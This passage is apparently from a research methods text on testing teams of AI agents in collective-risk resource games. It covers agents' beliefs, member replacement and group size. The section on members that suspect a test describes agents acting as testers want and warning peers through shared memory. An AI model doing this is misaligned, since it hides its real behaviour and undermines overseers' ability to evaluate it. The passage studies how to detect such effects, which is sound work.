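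The tester can check what members believe by asking them, in separate calls, what each joint action would now lead to. Huynh and colleagues similarly asked one player in each game whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually gave the right answer, which depends on the risk, but they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk was, so misunderstanding the stakes doesn't explain their behaviour. The answers were not fed back into the game, and no model's average contribution in these games differed from its usual average by more than 0.5 units.

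If members believe different things, the several-agents model should give each one its own beliefs. Discarding the runs where beliefs differ could bias the result, because the teams that share news well may also be the ones that coordinate well.

### When members suspect a test

Members that suspect a test may do what they think the tester wants to see, which could hide a group goal or create the appearance of one. One suspicious member is enough to cause this, since it can warn the others through the shared memory or chat.

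The tester can treat suspicion as another variable by running every condition both in a setting that looks like ordinary work and in one with obvious signs of an evaluation. This doubles the number of runs from 465 to 930. If the team responds to the points the same way in both settings, suspicion probably doesn't explain the result. If it responds differently, the result may not apply to the team's real work. Some members might suspect an evaluation even in the most realistic setting, so finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

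The study of shared pools is a partial example. Its original prompt named the game as a collective-risk social dilemma, which a model could recognise from published research. With the name and the moral language removed, most models still contributed when there was no risk. Their behaviour changed in the version that stated the goal, but that version also told players they were in a paid experiment, so we can't be sure which of the two caused the change.

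A company could also record how its deployed team of agents responds when real prices or penalties change. The agents would then have no test to notice, but other things may change at the same time.

### When the members change

A result applies only to the members that took part. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the other five had not contributed enough extra to cover the shortfall. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 coped better with the same replacement because they tended to contribute slightly more than necessary.

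Replacing a member with an unreliable one can be a useful test. If the same six players met repeatedly and kept shared notes, a group that pursued the target would learn to leave a margin for that member's errors, while a group that followed a fixed rule would keep failing by the same small amount.

The method of choosing members can matter as much as their behaviour. Huynh and colleagues used empirical game-theoretic analysis to simulate operators who keep copying whichever model earns more. With six agents in the population, this copying favoured the model that contributed least, and at *p* = 0.9 groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With thirty agents, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. In both cases the mix of models adapts to payoffs even if no individual model does. A test that runs long enough to include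 this selection may therefore find an agent that a shorter test wouldn't.

Larger groups also did worse in Riedl's preliminary runs, where each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8% in groups of 3 to 15 agents. *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that interaction can strengthen individual models' biases, create new ones or reverse the models' preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. A tester therefore can't assume that a result for three agents holds for thirty, and should repeat at least the most informative conditions whenever the team grows or one of its models is upgraded.
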